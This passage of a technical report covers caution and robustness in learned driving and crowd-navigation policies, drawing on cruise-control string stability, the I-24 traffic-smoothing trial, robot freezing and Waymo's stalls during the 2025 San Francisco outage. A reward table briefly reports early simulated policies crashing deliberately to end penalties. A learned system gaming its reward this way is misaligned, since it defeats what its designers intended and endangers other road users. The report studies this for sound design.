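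The team blames the benchmark because, in its reactive mode, the surrounding vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, as many did in DriveRL's training. A policy therefore cannot score higher by handling more natural behavior. In this report's terms, DriveRL is close to a specialist for the drivers it meets in the test. The explanation is plausible, but it also applies to Gigaflow and TerraZero, so their high scores are little evidence of how well either would drive among people.

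The self-play runs also show roughly how much additional variation lowers the score. The team added three disturbances to training: gaps in the record of other vehicles' movements, noise in the car's own dynamics, and sudden hard braking by a car ahead. The average score fell from 93.11 to 92.29. They do not report whether the policy became slower, kept larger margins or learned less well. They still chose self-play with extensive randomization for real vehicles. They describe a demonstration on a crowded city road but give no accident or speed figures for it.

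### A small amount of human driving

Self-play can also make a policy too bold. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. After about 63 years of simulated driving, the policy drove through narrow gaps and swerved around other vehicles. When tested among replayed recordings of human traffic, it caused a collision in 2.1 percent of scenes.

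They then added 30 minutes of human driving. They first trained a small imitator to predict the human driver's actions, and then kept it fixed while the main policy trained through self-play on

> self-play loss + λ · (average divergence of the policy's action probabilities from the imitator's).

The number λ sets how strongly training holds the policy to human habits. The comparison covers 10,000 test scenes.

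| | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human data | With 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused a collision with replayed human traffic | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Collided among copies of itself | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Left the road in replayed human traffic | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Reached the goal without collision or leaving the road | 96.7% | 96.8% | 97.3% |

Training with human data cut collisions by about two thirds, but the policy left the road about twice as often, so the share of fully successful drives hardly changed. The collisions it still caused were milder. In 2 percent of them, the change of speed at impact exceeded 15 miles per hour, compared with 23 percent for the policy trained without human data.

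The improved policy was also much slower. Its episodes lasted 64 steps on average, compared with 38 for self-play alone. Measured along the road, the self-play policy was on average 13.3 meters from where the human driver had been at the same moment, and the improved policy was 5.6 meters away. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute most of the larger error to driving very fast. Agents that discount later rewards have a reason to hurry, and copies of themselves may make room for them. The human data brought the policy closer to an ordinary pace, so its loss of speed is not conservatism as defined here.

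Human traffic alone was not a complete set of training partners either. Policies trained only among replayed human drivers caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of scenes with such drivers, fewer than any self-play policy. When every vehicle in the scene ran the same policy, the rate rose to between 0.8 and 1.2 percent. Replayed drivers never react, so these policies had no practice with vehicles that respond to them. Cornelisse and colleagues take this as a sign that reactive, changing partners contribute to robustness. But plain self-play agents had a similar collision rate among their own copies, about 1 percent. Combining self-play with human data produced the clear improvement on this test.

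Cornelisse and colleagues present their method as an alternative to Gigaflow's nine hand-tuned reward terms and its randomization, which they consider laborious and brittle. But their human data moves all agents toward common habits, while Gigaflow's weights make agents differ, so a designer could use both. Conditioning would vary the drivers, and human data would teach conventions that no reward weight describes, such as who yields at a side road.

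Replayed traffic is a limited substitute for human drivers. Some replayed cars hit the policy's car from behind, so the team counts only collisions the policy caused. The policies with human data caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 percent of the 200 hardest interactive scenes.

### What a caution setting cannot choose

These systems condition the policy on its own goals and vehicle, but not on who the neighboring drivers are. In the objective above, the policy receives w but still has to average over ξ.

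A merging car can press ahead of a neighbor or slot in behind. Slotting in behind always earns 0.6. Pressing ahead earns 1 if the neighbor is ordinary, but if the neighbor is reckless, the cars collide and the merging car loses 5C, where C is its caution setting. The car can't tell the two kinds of neighbor apart. If a share q of neighbors is reckless, pressing ahead is worthwhile only when

> (1 − q) − 5Cq > 0.6.

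| Reckless neighbors in training | Settings at which the car presses ahead |
|---|---|
| 5% | All, from 0 to 1 |
| 10% | Below 0.6 |
| 20% | Below 0.2 |
| 30% | Below 0.07 |

With C at 0.5, the car presses ahead if a tenth of the drivers it trained with were reckless, but gives way if a fifth were. The effect of a setting therefore depends on the drivers in training, and widening their range can still make the car more timid at every setting. A designer has to test each setting in traffic like that where the car will drive, and test again when that traffic changes.

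Even with a well-chosen C, the car earns less than it could. Suppose a tenth of neighbors are reckless and the true harm of a collision corresponds to C = 1. Always slotting in behind earns 0.6, and always pressing ahead earns 0.4. A car that recognized reckless neighbors would slot in behind them, press ahead of the others, and earn 0.96. No setting of C can reach that, because C changes how the car treats every neighbor, and the gain comes from treating reckless neighbors differently from the rest.

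To do so, the policy must infer an unfamiliar driver's type from behavior, and most of these systems are poorly equipped for it. Sisask and colleagues describe Gigaflow's network as having no memory. TerraZero's main policy has none either, and DriveRL sees only the last 0.8 seconds of other vehicles' movements. A neighboring car's current speed and position give some information about its driver, but they usually don't show how that driver responded to the last car that tried to merge. In TerraZero, there is also little to infer if a rule-based driver switches from cautious to assertive partway through an episode.

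The Tartu team trained one policy with memory. It collided more often and finished fewer routes than their policy without memory, even though it had 11 times as much simulated experience. The two networks also processed the scene very differently, so this comparison does not show that memory is useless.

A better test would be easy to run, because in self-play the simulator has every agent's reward weights. A team could train three versions of the policy in the same population: one without memory, one with memory, and one that receives its neighbors' weights directly. The third would show how much a policy gains from having those weights, and the second would show how much of that gain it can get by observing its neighbors. The test would also help explain why the other agent's caution mattered so little in collisions with reckless agents. If cautious agents avoided many more of these collisions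 when given the neighbor's weight, they had been failing to recognize the danger; otherwise, they probably could have done little to avoid them.

Such a test would still cover only unfamiliar drivers that differ in their weights. In pure self-play, all agents share one network and its conventions, so an agent might wait for a car from the side road whatever its weights. Varying the weights more widely would not necessarily produce a driver that expects that car to stop at the line.

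## How weak responses pass disturbances along a line of cars

When a driver on a busy highway slows briefly, the next car slows too, and so on down the line. If each car slows a little more than the one in front, a small dip in speed can become a stop-and-go wave. Low gain can cause this growth, even though it helps when many controllers correct one shared error. In a line, each car corrects its own gap, and any change in its speed disturbs the car behind it.

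### The condition for string stability

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed, or at a set distance behind a slower car. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, describe it with a standard following law:

> acceleration = k₁(gap − minimum gap − τ·speed) + k₂(leader's speed − own speed).

Here τ is the time gap, k₁ is the gain on the gap error, and k₂ is the gain on the speed difference. At 25 meters per second, with a minimum gap of 2 meters and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the target gap to the car ahead is 39.5 meters.

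Suppose the leader's speed u oscillates slightly around a steady value at ω radians per second, and v is the follower's speed. Differentiating the law removes the minimum gap and turns the gap into a difference in speed:

> v″ = k₁(u − v − τv′) + k₂(u′ − v′).

In a steady oscillation, taking a derivative is the same as multiplying by iω, where i is the square root of −1. Collecting the terms in u and v gives the speed ratio between successive cars:

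> v/u = (k₁ + iωk₂) / (k₁ − ω² + iω(k₁τ + k₂)).

The size of this ratio, G, is the factor by which the oscillation grows from one car to the next:

> G² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁τ + k₂)²ω²).

A line of identical cars is string stable if G is at most 1 for every ω. Requiring the numerator to be no larger than the denominator, and canceling, leaves

> ω² ≥ k₁(2 − k₁τ² − 2k₂τ).

The left side can be as close to zero as we like, because a disturbance can be as slow as we like. The condition therefore holds for every ω only if

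> k₁τ² + 2k₂τ ≥ 2.

A car that responds too weakly to the car ahead can amplify a slowdown. If the leader slows by 1 meter per second and stays at the lower speed, the follower's target gap shrinks by τ meters, where τ is the time gap in seconds. With a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the follower can drift 1.5 meters closer while it slows down. If it responds so weakly that it drifts closer than that, it has to slow below the leader's speed to reopen the gap, and the next car then faces a larger drop in speed than the follower did.

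### Weak gains and long gaps have opposite effects

The next table applies the condition to three cars. The growth figures are for the oscillation that grows fastest.

| k₁ | k₂ | Time gap τ | k₁τ² + 2k₂τ | Growth per car | Growth over ten cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 s | 2.25 | None | None |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 s | 1.125 | 1.08 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.4 s | 2.02 | None | None |

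Halving both gains makes the line unstable. In the one-variable calculation, training over effectiveness values from 1/4 to 4 roughly halved the gain, though a policy trained in traffic need not weaken both gains equally. A disturbance that grows by 8 percent per car is hard to notice from inside any one car. Only slow disturbances grow, those with cycles longer than about 21 seconds, and growth is fastest at about 32 seconds. A test that measured only how a follower handles sudden braking by its leader could easily miss this growth.

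Lengthening the time gap to about 2.4 seconds makes the line stable again with the same gains. People would call both a weak response and a long gap conservative, but a weak response makes waves grow while a long gap makes them shrink. A designer who knows only that training has made a policy more cautious can't tell whether the policy will help or harm the cars behind.

The longer gap takes up road space, as Gunter, Janssen and colleagues point out. With cars 5 meters long and a minimum gap of 2 meters, a lane moving at 25 meters per second carries about 2,020 cars an hour at a time gap of 1.5 seconds, and about 1,340 at 2.4 seconds. Keeping the longer gap to make up for a weak response therefore avoids waves but reduces the lane's capacity by about a third.

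### Why delay also limits high gains

The condition seems to suggest that a stronger response is always better. But engines and brakes take time to act, and a car that responds strongly to old information overcorrects. If every command takes effect d seconds late, the same derivation shows that a line is string stable when it meets the earlier condition and also

> (k₁τ + k₂)·d ≤ 1/2.

The first condition sets a lower limit on the gains, and the second sets an upper limit. Gains can satisfy both only if the time gap is more than twice the delay. The next table shows the largest growth per car at a time gap of 1.5 seconds.

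| k₁ | k₂ | No delay | Delay of half a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | None | None |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | None | 1.48 |

With the delay, only the middle pair of gains avoids amplifying disturbances. The weak gains amplify slow waves with a period of about 26 seconds, while the strong gains amplify quick ones with a period of less than 3 seconds. With the strong gains, each car still settles down behind a steady leader, so the amplification would not show up in a test with one follower and a constant speed.

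Training on a wide range of delays could therefore harm the cars behind. To stay safe at the longest delay, a policy may lower its gains so far that slow waves grow at the car's actual delay.

### Tests of commercial cruise control

Cars on sale in 2018 had gains well below the lower limit. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven models from that year, made by two manufacturers. There were two sedans, a hybrid hatchback and four SUVs. In each test, one of these cars followed a lead car with its adaptive cruise control on, at either the shortest or the longest distance setting. The lead car drove four kinds of speed profile:

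- swings between 55 and 49 mph and between 55 and 45 mph, holding each speed for at least 30 seconds
- steps from 35 up to 55 mph and back
- steps from 65 up to 75 mph and back
- dips of 6, 10, 15 and 20 mph from 55 mph, each lasting five seconds

The team recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving with GPS receivers. For each car and setting, they then found the gains, time gap, minimum gap and delay that made the car-following law best match the measured speeds. In their version of the law, the delay applies to the car's readings of the gap and the leader's speed. They fitted the law to part of the first profile and checked it on the rest of the data.

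All fourteen combinations of car and setting were string unstable. The fitted k₁ ranged from 0.012 to 0.071 and k₂ from 0.116 to 0.338, with time gaps τ from 0.54 to 2.05 seconds. Even without delay, string stability requires k₁τ² + 2k₂τ to be at least 2, and these values give between 0.30 and 0.89.

The longest setting reduced the growth of disturbances on most of the cars, but less than it could have. All seven had a lower k₂ at the longest setting than at the shortest, so they responded more weakly while keeping a longer gap. The full-size sedan scored 0.74 on the condition at its longest setting. With the gains from its shortest setting, it would have scored 1.61, still too low but much closer to 2. On the compact SUV from the second manufacturer, disturbances grew at almost the same rate at both settings. Its fitted delay was twice as long at the longest setting, which may have canceled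 the benefit of the longer gap.

Stronger gains alone would not have fixed every car. At its shortest setting, the full-size sedan kept a time gap of 0.82 seconds but, according to the fit, acted on readings 0.95 seconds old. In the fitted law, slow waves grow whatever the gains are when the delay is longer than the time gap. The full-size SUV had the same problem. The delays are uncertain, however, because the team's search allowed at most 1 second and six of the fourteen estimates are within 0.1 seconds of that limit.

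Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues also tested a real line of seven of the full-size sedans, all at the shortest setting, behind a computer-controlled lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each sedan slowed more than the one in front. The last fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its cruise control worked, so the driver had to take over. The drop in speed had grown from 6 to 25 mph over seven cars, or about 23 percent per car. The fitted law had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 34 mph.

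The earlier study by Gunter, Janssen and colleagues also found that a 2015 luxury electric car was string unstable, and it cites tests from 2003 and 2014 with similar results. But in its simulations, a moderately long line of these cars still damped some disturbances. The derivation predicts this because an unstable line amplifies only oscillations that are slow enough.

Neither study compared the systems with human drivers, who also create waves, so cruise control may still have been an improvement. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, engineers designed these systems by hand, and nothing in the tests suggests that randomized training produced their low gains. The tests show how weak and late responses affect a line of cars, whatever the cause of those responses. The tested cars are now at least eight years old, and manufacturers may have changed their systems since.

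### A learned follower that damps waves

Training doesn't have to produce a weak follower. In *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021) trained a follower in simulation behind a leader whose speed varied at random between 0 and 16.6 meters per second and who sometimes stopped. The follower earned reward for staying close to the desired gap and lost reward for jerky motion and for situations that called for hard braking.

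The team then put five copies of the follower in a line, first behind a randomly varying leader and then behind a recorded driver from Naples. In both cases, accelerations became gentler from each car to the next. The first three copies also drove more smoothly than the three people who had followed the Naples driver in the original experiment. Versions trained for time gaps of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds damped disturbances regardless of their order in the line.

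At a time gap of 1 second, the condition requires k₁ + 2k₂ to be at least 2, while the highest value among the commercial cars was 0.73. The learned policy is not linear, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the policy responds much more strongly than those cars. The policy also learned to respond to small differences in speed, although its reward depended on speed differences only when the car was closing in fast. Hart and colleagues think it did so because an early response prevents a critical situation later. In the stable example above, the response to speed differences contributes 1.8 of the 2.25, so the policy's response to small differences may be why the line was stable.

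Training with a widely varying random leader did not make the follower respond weakly, perhaps because only the leader's behavior varied. The follower's own commands always took effect immediately and exactly as intended. In the one-variable calculation, only uncertainty about the effect of a correction lowered the gain. The missing delay is also the main weakness of the result, because delay limits how strongly a real car can respond. Hart and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. The line also had only five followers, so a disturbance that grew by a few percent per car at some untested frequency would be easy to miss.

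Researchers could test whether randomization itself makes waves grow by training the same follower over narrow and wide ranges and measuring G for each version. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) describes a suitable simulation. The first car replays speeds from standard test cycles, and a learned policy drives the third car, which varies in mass, air drag, engine torque, engine inertia and tire grip. Engine inertia changes how quickly the car responds to the throttle, so the simulation includes some of the lag that Hart and colleagues left out.

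### From a ring road to a highway

A controlled car can also damp waves that human drivers create. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a review, describes an experiment with about 20 cars on a circular track. The drivers were told only to keep a safe distance, and a lasting stop-and-go wave formed within about 90 seconds. The wave soon disappeared when one car switched to automatic control, then came back when a person took over again. Because the wave returned, this is strong evidence that the controlled car caused the improvement, at least on a closed, single-lane track. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) report in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* that one controlled car in such experiments cut the variance in speed by 50 to 80 percent and fuel use by 20 to 40 percent.

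A consortium of universities and carmakers tried this on a highway in November 2022. In *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe how 100 controlled cars joined the traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The cars drove in the morning rush hour for five days, according to Caltrans' *A Roadmap For Flow Smoothing Via Connected And Automated Vehicles(CAV) In California*. The organizers expected controlled cars to make up only 1 to 3 percent of the traffic.

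A central program, the speed planner, estimated traffic conditions along the road and sent each car a target speed. In the learned version, a neural network in the car then adjusted its ordinary cruise control, which it could do by changing the set speed and choosing a time gap of about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. The network did not receive the distance to the car ahead, so the cruise control still controlled the spacing.

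A target speed can provide much of the benefit of a long gap. If we add a third term, k₃(target speed − own speed), to the car-following law with halved gains and set k₃ = 0.09, the line becomes string stable at a time gap of 1.5 seconds. The new term makes the car resist changes in speed exactly as an extra 0.9 seconds of time gap would. But the term is zero when traffic moves at the target speed, so the car takes up no more road than before. This works only if the target is about right. If the target is 5 meters per second too high, the car follows 4.5 meters too closely, and if it is 5 too low, the car follows 4.5 meters too far back. The planner's target could be off because one of its main sources of traffic data was about three minutes out of date.

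### What the reward had to include

Jang and colleagues trained their networks in a single simulated lane. The first car replayed a recorded drive on Interstate 24, the controlled car came next, and up to 24 simulated drivers followed it. These drivers used the Intelligent Driver Model with one fixed set of parameters, chosen to make waves grow among them. The variety in training came from the recordings. The team tried several rewards before finding one that worked.

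| Version | Main terms in the reward | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car's own fuel use and acceleration | Very large gaps, and some deliberate crashes that ended the penalties |
| 2 | Also a penalty for gaps outside set limits | Still crashes and large gaps, with no fuel saved overall |
| 3 | Also the fuel used by the 24 cars behind | No crashes, 20% more miles per gallon overall, but always the largest gap allowed |
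| 4 | Also a small penalty on the gap itself | Reasonable gaps, 23% more miles per gallon |
| 5 (used in the trial) | Also a penalty for departing from the target speed | Reasonable gaps, 23% more miles per gallon |

The overall savings appeared in the first version whose reward counted the cars behind. That version also looked further ahead in time, so the change in reward may not explain all of the savings. A car trained only on its own comfort and fuel use had no incentive to limit the disturbances it passed on. Lin and colleagues' merging policy loses reward when the first car behind it brakes, but a wave can start with a dip in speed too small for that car's driver to notice.

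The gap penalty in version 4 did not reduce the savings, although that version was also the first to receive target speeds. Jang and colleagues note that without a penalty of this kind, the best way to save fuel is to stop.

Low speed was a separate problem. The team trained one controller for slow traffic and another for fast traffic, then tested both in simulations where 4 percent of cars were controlled. The table shows miles per gallon and average speed with one of the speed planner's two versions.

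| Simulated traffic | No controlled cars | Low-speed controller | High-speed controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 33.6 mpg, 11.6 mph | 36.0 mpg, 12.7 mph | 33.9 mpg, 12.0 mph |
| Stop-and-go wave | 37.9 mpg, 40.1 mph | 46.5 mpg, 39.5 mph | 37.4 mpg, 40.2 mph |
| Free flow | 36.9 mpg, 71.9 mph | 49.2 mpg, 52.1 mph | 36.8 mpg, 72.1 mph |

In the stop-and-go wave, the low-speed controller saved a lot of fuel and barely slowed traffic. In free flow, it saved even more, but only by holding traffic to 52 mph on an open road. Judged by fuel alone, that would have been its best result. The team used the low-speed controller below 60 mph and the other controller above it, which gave up the fuel savings in free flow.

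In an earlier simulation of a California freeway, the team trained a controller with 10 percent of cars controlled and a downstream speed limit of 5 meters per second. It cut average fuel use by 25 percent without reducing the flow of traffic. Although training never varied either value, the controller still saved fuel with shares of controlled cars and speed limits well outside those it had trained on.

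### Evidence from the highway

There is less evidence from real roads. brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a secondhand summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers, reports energy savings of 15 to 20 percent around the controlled cars. This figure is harder to trust than the ring-road result because highway traffic varies from minute to minute for many reasons, and nobody can rerun the same rush hour without the controlled cars.

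*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) analyzes one car in the same trial that used a hand-designed controller instead of a learned one. It reports that this car dissipated a stop-and-go wave in dense traffic. If so, a controller can damp waves without being learned, and one suitable car among many human drivers can be enough. But waves can also fade for other reasons, such as cars leaving the lane, and the researchers could not switch the controller off to see whether the same wave returned.

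### When other cars fill the gap

A highway also differs from a ring road in that other drivers can change lanes, so they may cut into the long gap that a controlled car leaves to absorb a wave.

The car from the earlier example, with gains of 0.1 and 0.3 and a time gap of 2.4 seconds, keeps 62 meters from its leader at 25 meters per second. If a 5-meter car traveling at the same speed moves into the middle of that space, the gap drops to 28.5 meters. Under its car-following law, the car then brakes at more than 3 meters per second squared and loses about 4.3 meters per second before it recovers. This drop in speed is larger than the one that started the disturbance in the eight-car test. The cars behind will damp it if they respond in the same way, but ordinary drivers may amplify it. Once the car has reopened its gap, another driver can cut in.

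A gap that makes a line stable in theory can therefore create new disturbances in traffic. The string stability condition does not account for this because it assumes that no cars enter or leave the line. A policy could reduce these disturbances by accepting the shorter gap for a while after a car cuts in, then reopening it slowly. It would learn to do this in training only if the simulated drivers changed lanes, and did so more often in front of longer gaps.

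To account for this problem, the Nashville team built a lane-changing model from recorded data and used it to test how their controllers coped with cars entering and leaving the lane. For an earlier controller that set the acceleration directly, they also forced the car to speed up whenever its gap exceeded both 120 meters and six seconds of travel. According to Caltrans, the controllers had to balance following the speed planner with not falling too far behind in traffic.

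The trial could also show how often people cut in. Cameras recorded the path of every vehicle along four miles of the highway, so researchers can compare lane changes in front of controlled cars with those in front of ordinary cars at the same speed and traffic density. By counting cut-ins at each gap length, designers could make their simulated drivers respond realistically, then look for the gap at which a car absorbs more disturbance than it causes.

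## Robots and driverless cars that stop because others are unpredictable

A car that responds weakly can make the cars behind it slow down more than it did, and a machine that stops can block everyone. Robots sometimes stop in crowds even though the people around them would have let them through. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, call this the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner (the program that chooses the robot's path) rates every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stands still or makes unnecessary detours.

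Such a planner typically predicts each person's route separately, without accounting for how people will react to the robot, and looks for a path that avoids them all. In his doctoral thesis, Trautman describes how simple predictions of this kind spread out until they leave no room for the robot. These planners aren't trained in randomized simulations, but a policy trained among people who never react would face much the same problem.

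### How a crowd closes every path

In this invented example, a robot has to cross a hall 10 meters square along one of ten parallel strips, each 1 meter wide. Each person stays in one strip while the robot crosses and is equally likely to be in any of the ten. With n people in the hall, the chance that a given strip is clear is 0.9ⁿ.

| People in the hall | Positions unknown: a given strip is clear | Positions known exactly: at least one strip is clear | Positions unknown, but nine in ten people step aside: a given strip is clear |
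|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 79% | 82% |
| 30 | 4% | 37% | 74% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 61% |

Suppose the planner sends the robot forward only if the strip is at least 90 percent likely to be clear. If the planner doesn't know where people are, the robot will cross with one person in the hall but stop with two, because the strip is then only 81 percent likely to be clear.

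Perfect prediction solves the problem in a sparse crowd. But with 50 people, or one for every 2 square meters, there is usually no empty strip. Even ten people can block the hall by walking side by side. In a similar example from Trautman, people walking shoulder to shoulder force the robot to go around them even if they are willing to let it pass. Trautman and Krause conclude that uncertainty about individuals has "little to do with" freezing, which fits the dense crowds in this example but is too strong for the sparse ones.

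In the last column, the planner has no more information about people's positions than in the first, but it assumes that nine in ten people in the robot's way will step aside, so each person blocks a given strip with a probability of only 1 percent. If the planner also had people's positions, it could pick a strip with one person in it, and the robot would have a 90 percent chance of getting through, however many people were elsewhere.

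The planner's estimate of how many people will step aside has to be right, though. If only half of them do, the chance of a clear strip among 20 people is 36 percent, but the planner still calculates it as 82 percent.

### Planning for people to make room

To include people's reactions, Trautman and Krause developed a model called interacting Gaussian processes. It starts with a separate probability distribution over each person's possible routes and another over the robot's. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of routes by a factor for every pair of travelers at every moment,

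> 1 − α · exp(−d/(2h²)),

where d is the distance between the two. The number h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model avoids close encounters. The factor is near 1 for people far apart and falls to 1 − α if they would collide.

A combination of routes in which the robot and a person both turn slightly can therefore be more probable than one in which both go straight. The planner searches for the most probable combination, and the robot takes the first step of its route. The planner then searches again using new observations.

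Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this by having a robot travel 6 meters through a university cafeteria crowd at lunchtime. Over about three months, the team completed 488 runs with four planners and, for comparison, human operators steering by remote control. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a meter of someone and neither was making progress toward avoiding a collision. An operator stopped the robot when this happened.

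The noncooperative planner predicted people's routes and likely destinations but not their reactions to the robot. One of the two cooperative planners used the same destination information. The last column below shows the cooperative planners' rates, recalculated from the paper's counts as if those planners had met the same mix of crowd densities as the noncooperative one.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, adjusted for crowd density |
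|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperative, with likely destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The team reports that the noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the better cooperative one. Part of that difference arose because the noncooperative planner ran more often in dense crowds. After adjustment for crowd density, it was still unsafe about twice as often, though the adjusted figures depend on a few runs in the densest crowds. Above 0.8 people per square meter, where people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, all three planners in the table consistently failed.

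A fourth planner moved the robot only straight ahead and adjusted its speed to avoid collisions. It was always safe, but because it assumed that nobody would make room, it stopped the robot completely when the density rose above 0.55 people per square meter. The noncooperative planner made the same assumption but could steer, so it sent the robot creeping along the walls to get around the crowd. This was dangerous because the robot couldn't steer precisely enough.

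People's willingness to make room also depended on how the robot looked and moved. They barely noticed its first version in a crowd, so the team gave it camera arms, a head and a sun hat. When the cooperative robot was blocked, it turned on the spot to look for a way through. If a robot stood still instead, people could not tell whether it was waiting for them or switched off. An operator had to stay within a few meters during every run, which the team acknowledges probably affected the crowd.

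### When people do not make room

*Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting* (2020) supports the idea that a planner should predict people's reactions. In a test with a real robot and five people, the robot was either too conservative or unsafe when its predictions ignored its own plans, depending on how much weight it gave to risk. Predicting how people would respond to each possible plan helped.

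However, the robot need not assume that people will cooperate. *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) criticizes earlier methods for assuming cooperation and models each person as making independent decisions. *Prediction-for-CompAction* (2024) describes a simulated crowd lined up at a narrow door. A robot that counted on cooperation squeezed through the line and could do worse than one that went around.

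The most direct challenge comes from Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*. They ran a study with 80 participants at two sites, in Michigan and Toulouse. Two people at a time built towers of blocks at tables around a small workspace while a robot crossed their paths. The robot used the same planner throughout with five ways of predicting people:

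- ignore them
- assume they stand still
- assume they keep their current speed and direction
- predict their movements with a neural network
- assume they share the work of avoiding a collision

The cooperative model did not improve on the simpler ones. Participants often did not cooperate with the robot in return, and the robot's more efficient movement often made them less efficient or less comfortable. The study doesn't refute the cafeteria results, because two people cannot block every path as a dense crowd can, but it does show that people's willingness to yield depends on the setting. People busy with a task in a tight space may yield less than people carrying lunch across a cafeteria.

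*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that robots become overcautious or overaggressive at crowd densities much lower than those that make them stop completely. It cites a threefold loss of performance between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square meter, and gives the example of a driverless car creeping across an intersection.

### Yielding as part of the training range

A designer can vary pedestrians' speeds, sizes and destinations widely and still leave out whether they yield. The next example, also invented, shows what a policy would learn from different mixtures. A person stands in the robot's way. The robot can do one of three things:

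- Wait until the person leaves, which earns 0.4.
- Edge forward and see whether the person steps aside. The robot earns 1 if they do and goes back to waiting if they don't. Edging forward costs 0.1 either way.
- Push straight through, which earns 1 if the person steps aside and −5 if they don't.

If a share s of people step aside, edging forward earns 0.6s + 0.3 on average, and pushing through earns 6s − 5.

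| People who step aside in training | Best behavior |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 17% | Wait |
| 17% to 98% | Edge forward and watch |
| More than 98% | Push through |

A robot trained only with people who never yield learns to wait, even if their walking speeds vary more widely. If everyone in training yields, it learns to push through without checking. A robot trained with both kinds of people learns to find out which kind it faces, and in this example almost any mixture works. Gigaflow's caution setting could shift the limits on which mixtures work, but a robot trained without yielding people still could not learn how they behave.

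The robot also has to be able to see the response in time. The pedestrians must react to what the robot does, so replayed recordings won't work.

Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, point out that a reward with large collision penalties can also encourage a robot to freeze in dense crowds. They added smaller penalties for coming too close to people and reduced them as the number of nearby people grew, so that their sum would not overwhelm the reward for reaching the goal. They trained a simulated robot among 11 to 16 pedestrians in a space 3 meters square and tested it with up to 21. It reached its goal in more than 99 percent of episodes, avoided all collisions in 86 percent, and froze much less than conventional planners. Varying the number of people in training therefore need not make a robot freeze, at least among simulated pedestrians who follow fixed rules.

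### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in these requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion.

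In a filing to state regulators, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above the usual number, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

According to the filing, cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and in over 96 percent of those cases the car later continued by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently because it counted each stop as a separate car.

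The cars delayed emergency services as well as ordinary traffic. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reproduces the mayor's 5:46 p.m. message to Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck. In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, Mary Ellen Carroll of the city's emergency department said that her dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times. In at least one case, emergency staff waited 53 minutes for an answer.

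Each request may have been reasonable by itself, but the outage caused many cars to send requests at once. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 remote employees each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If 35 requests arrive each minute, the cars wait only briefly, but if 50 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 cars a minute, and after 20 minutes a new request takes five minutes to reach the front. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that Waymo disclosed at a city hearing that about 70 people were on duty for its global fleet at any time. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars, which means roughly one person for every 36 cars.

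Smith observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, and that this is hard to fix if the company treats each car as independent. Somebody may have to free one particular car before the rest can move.

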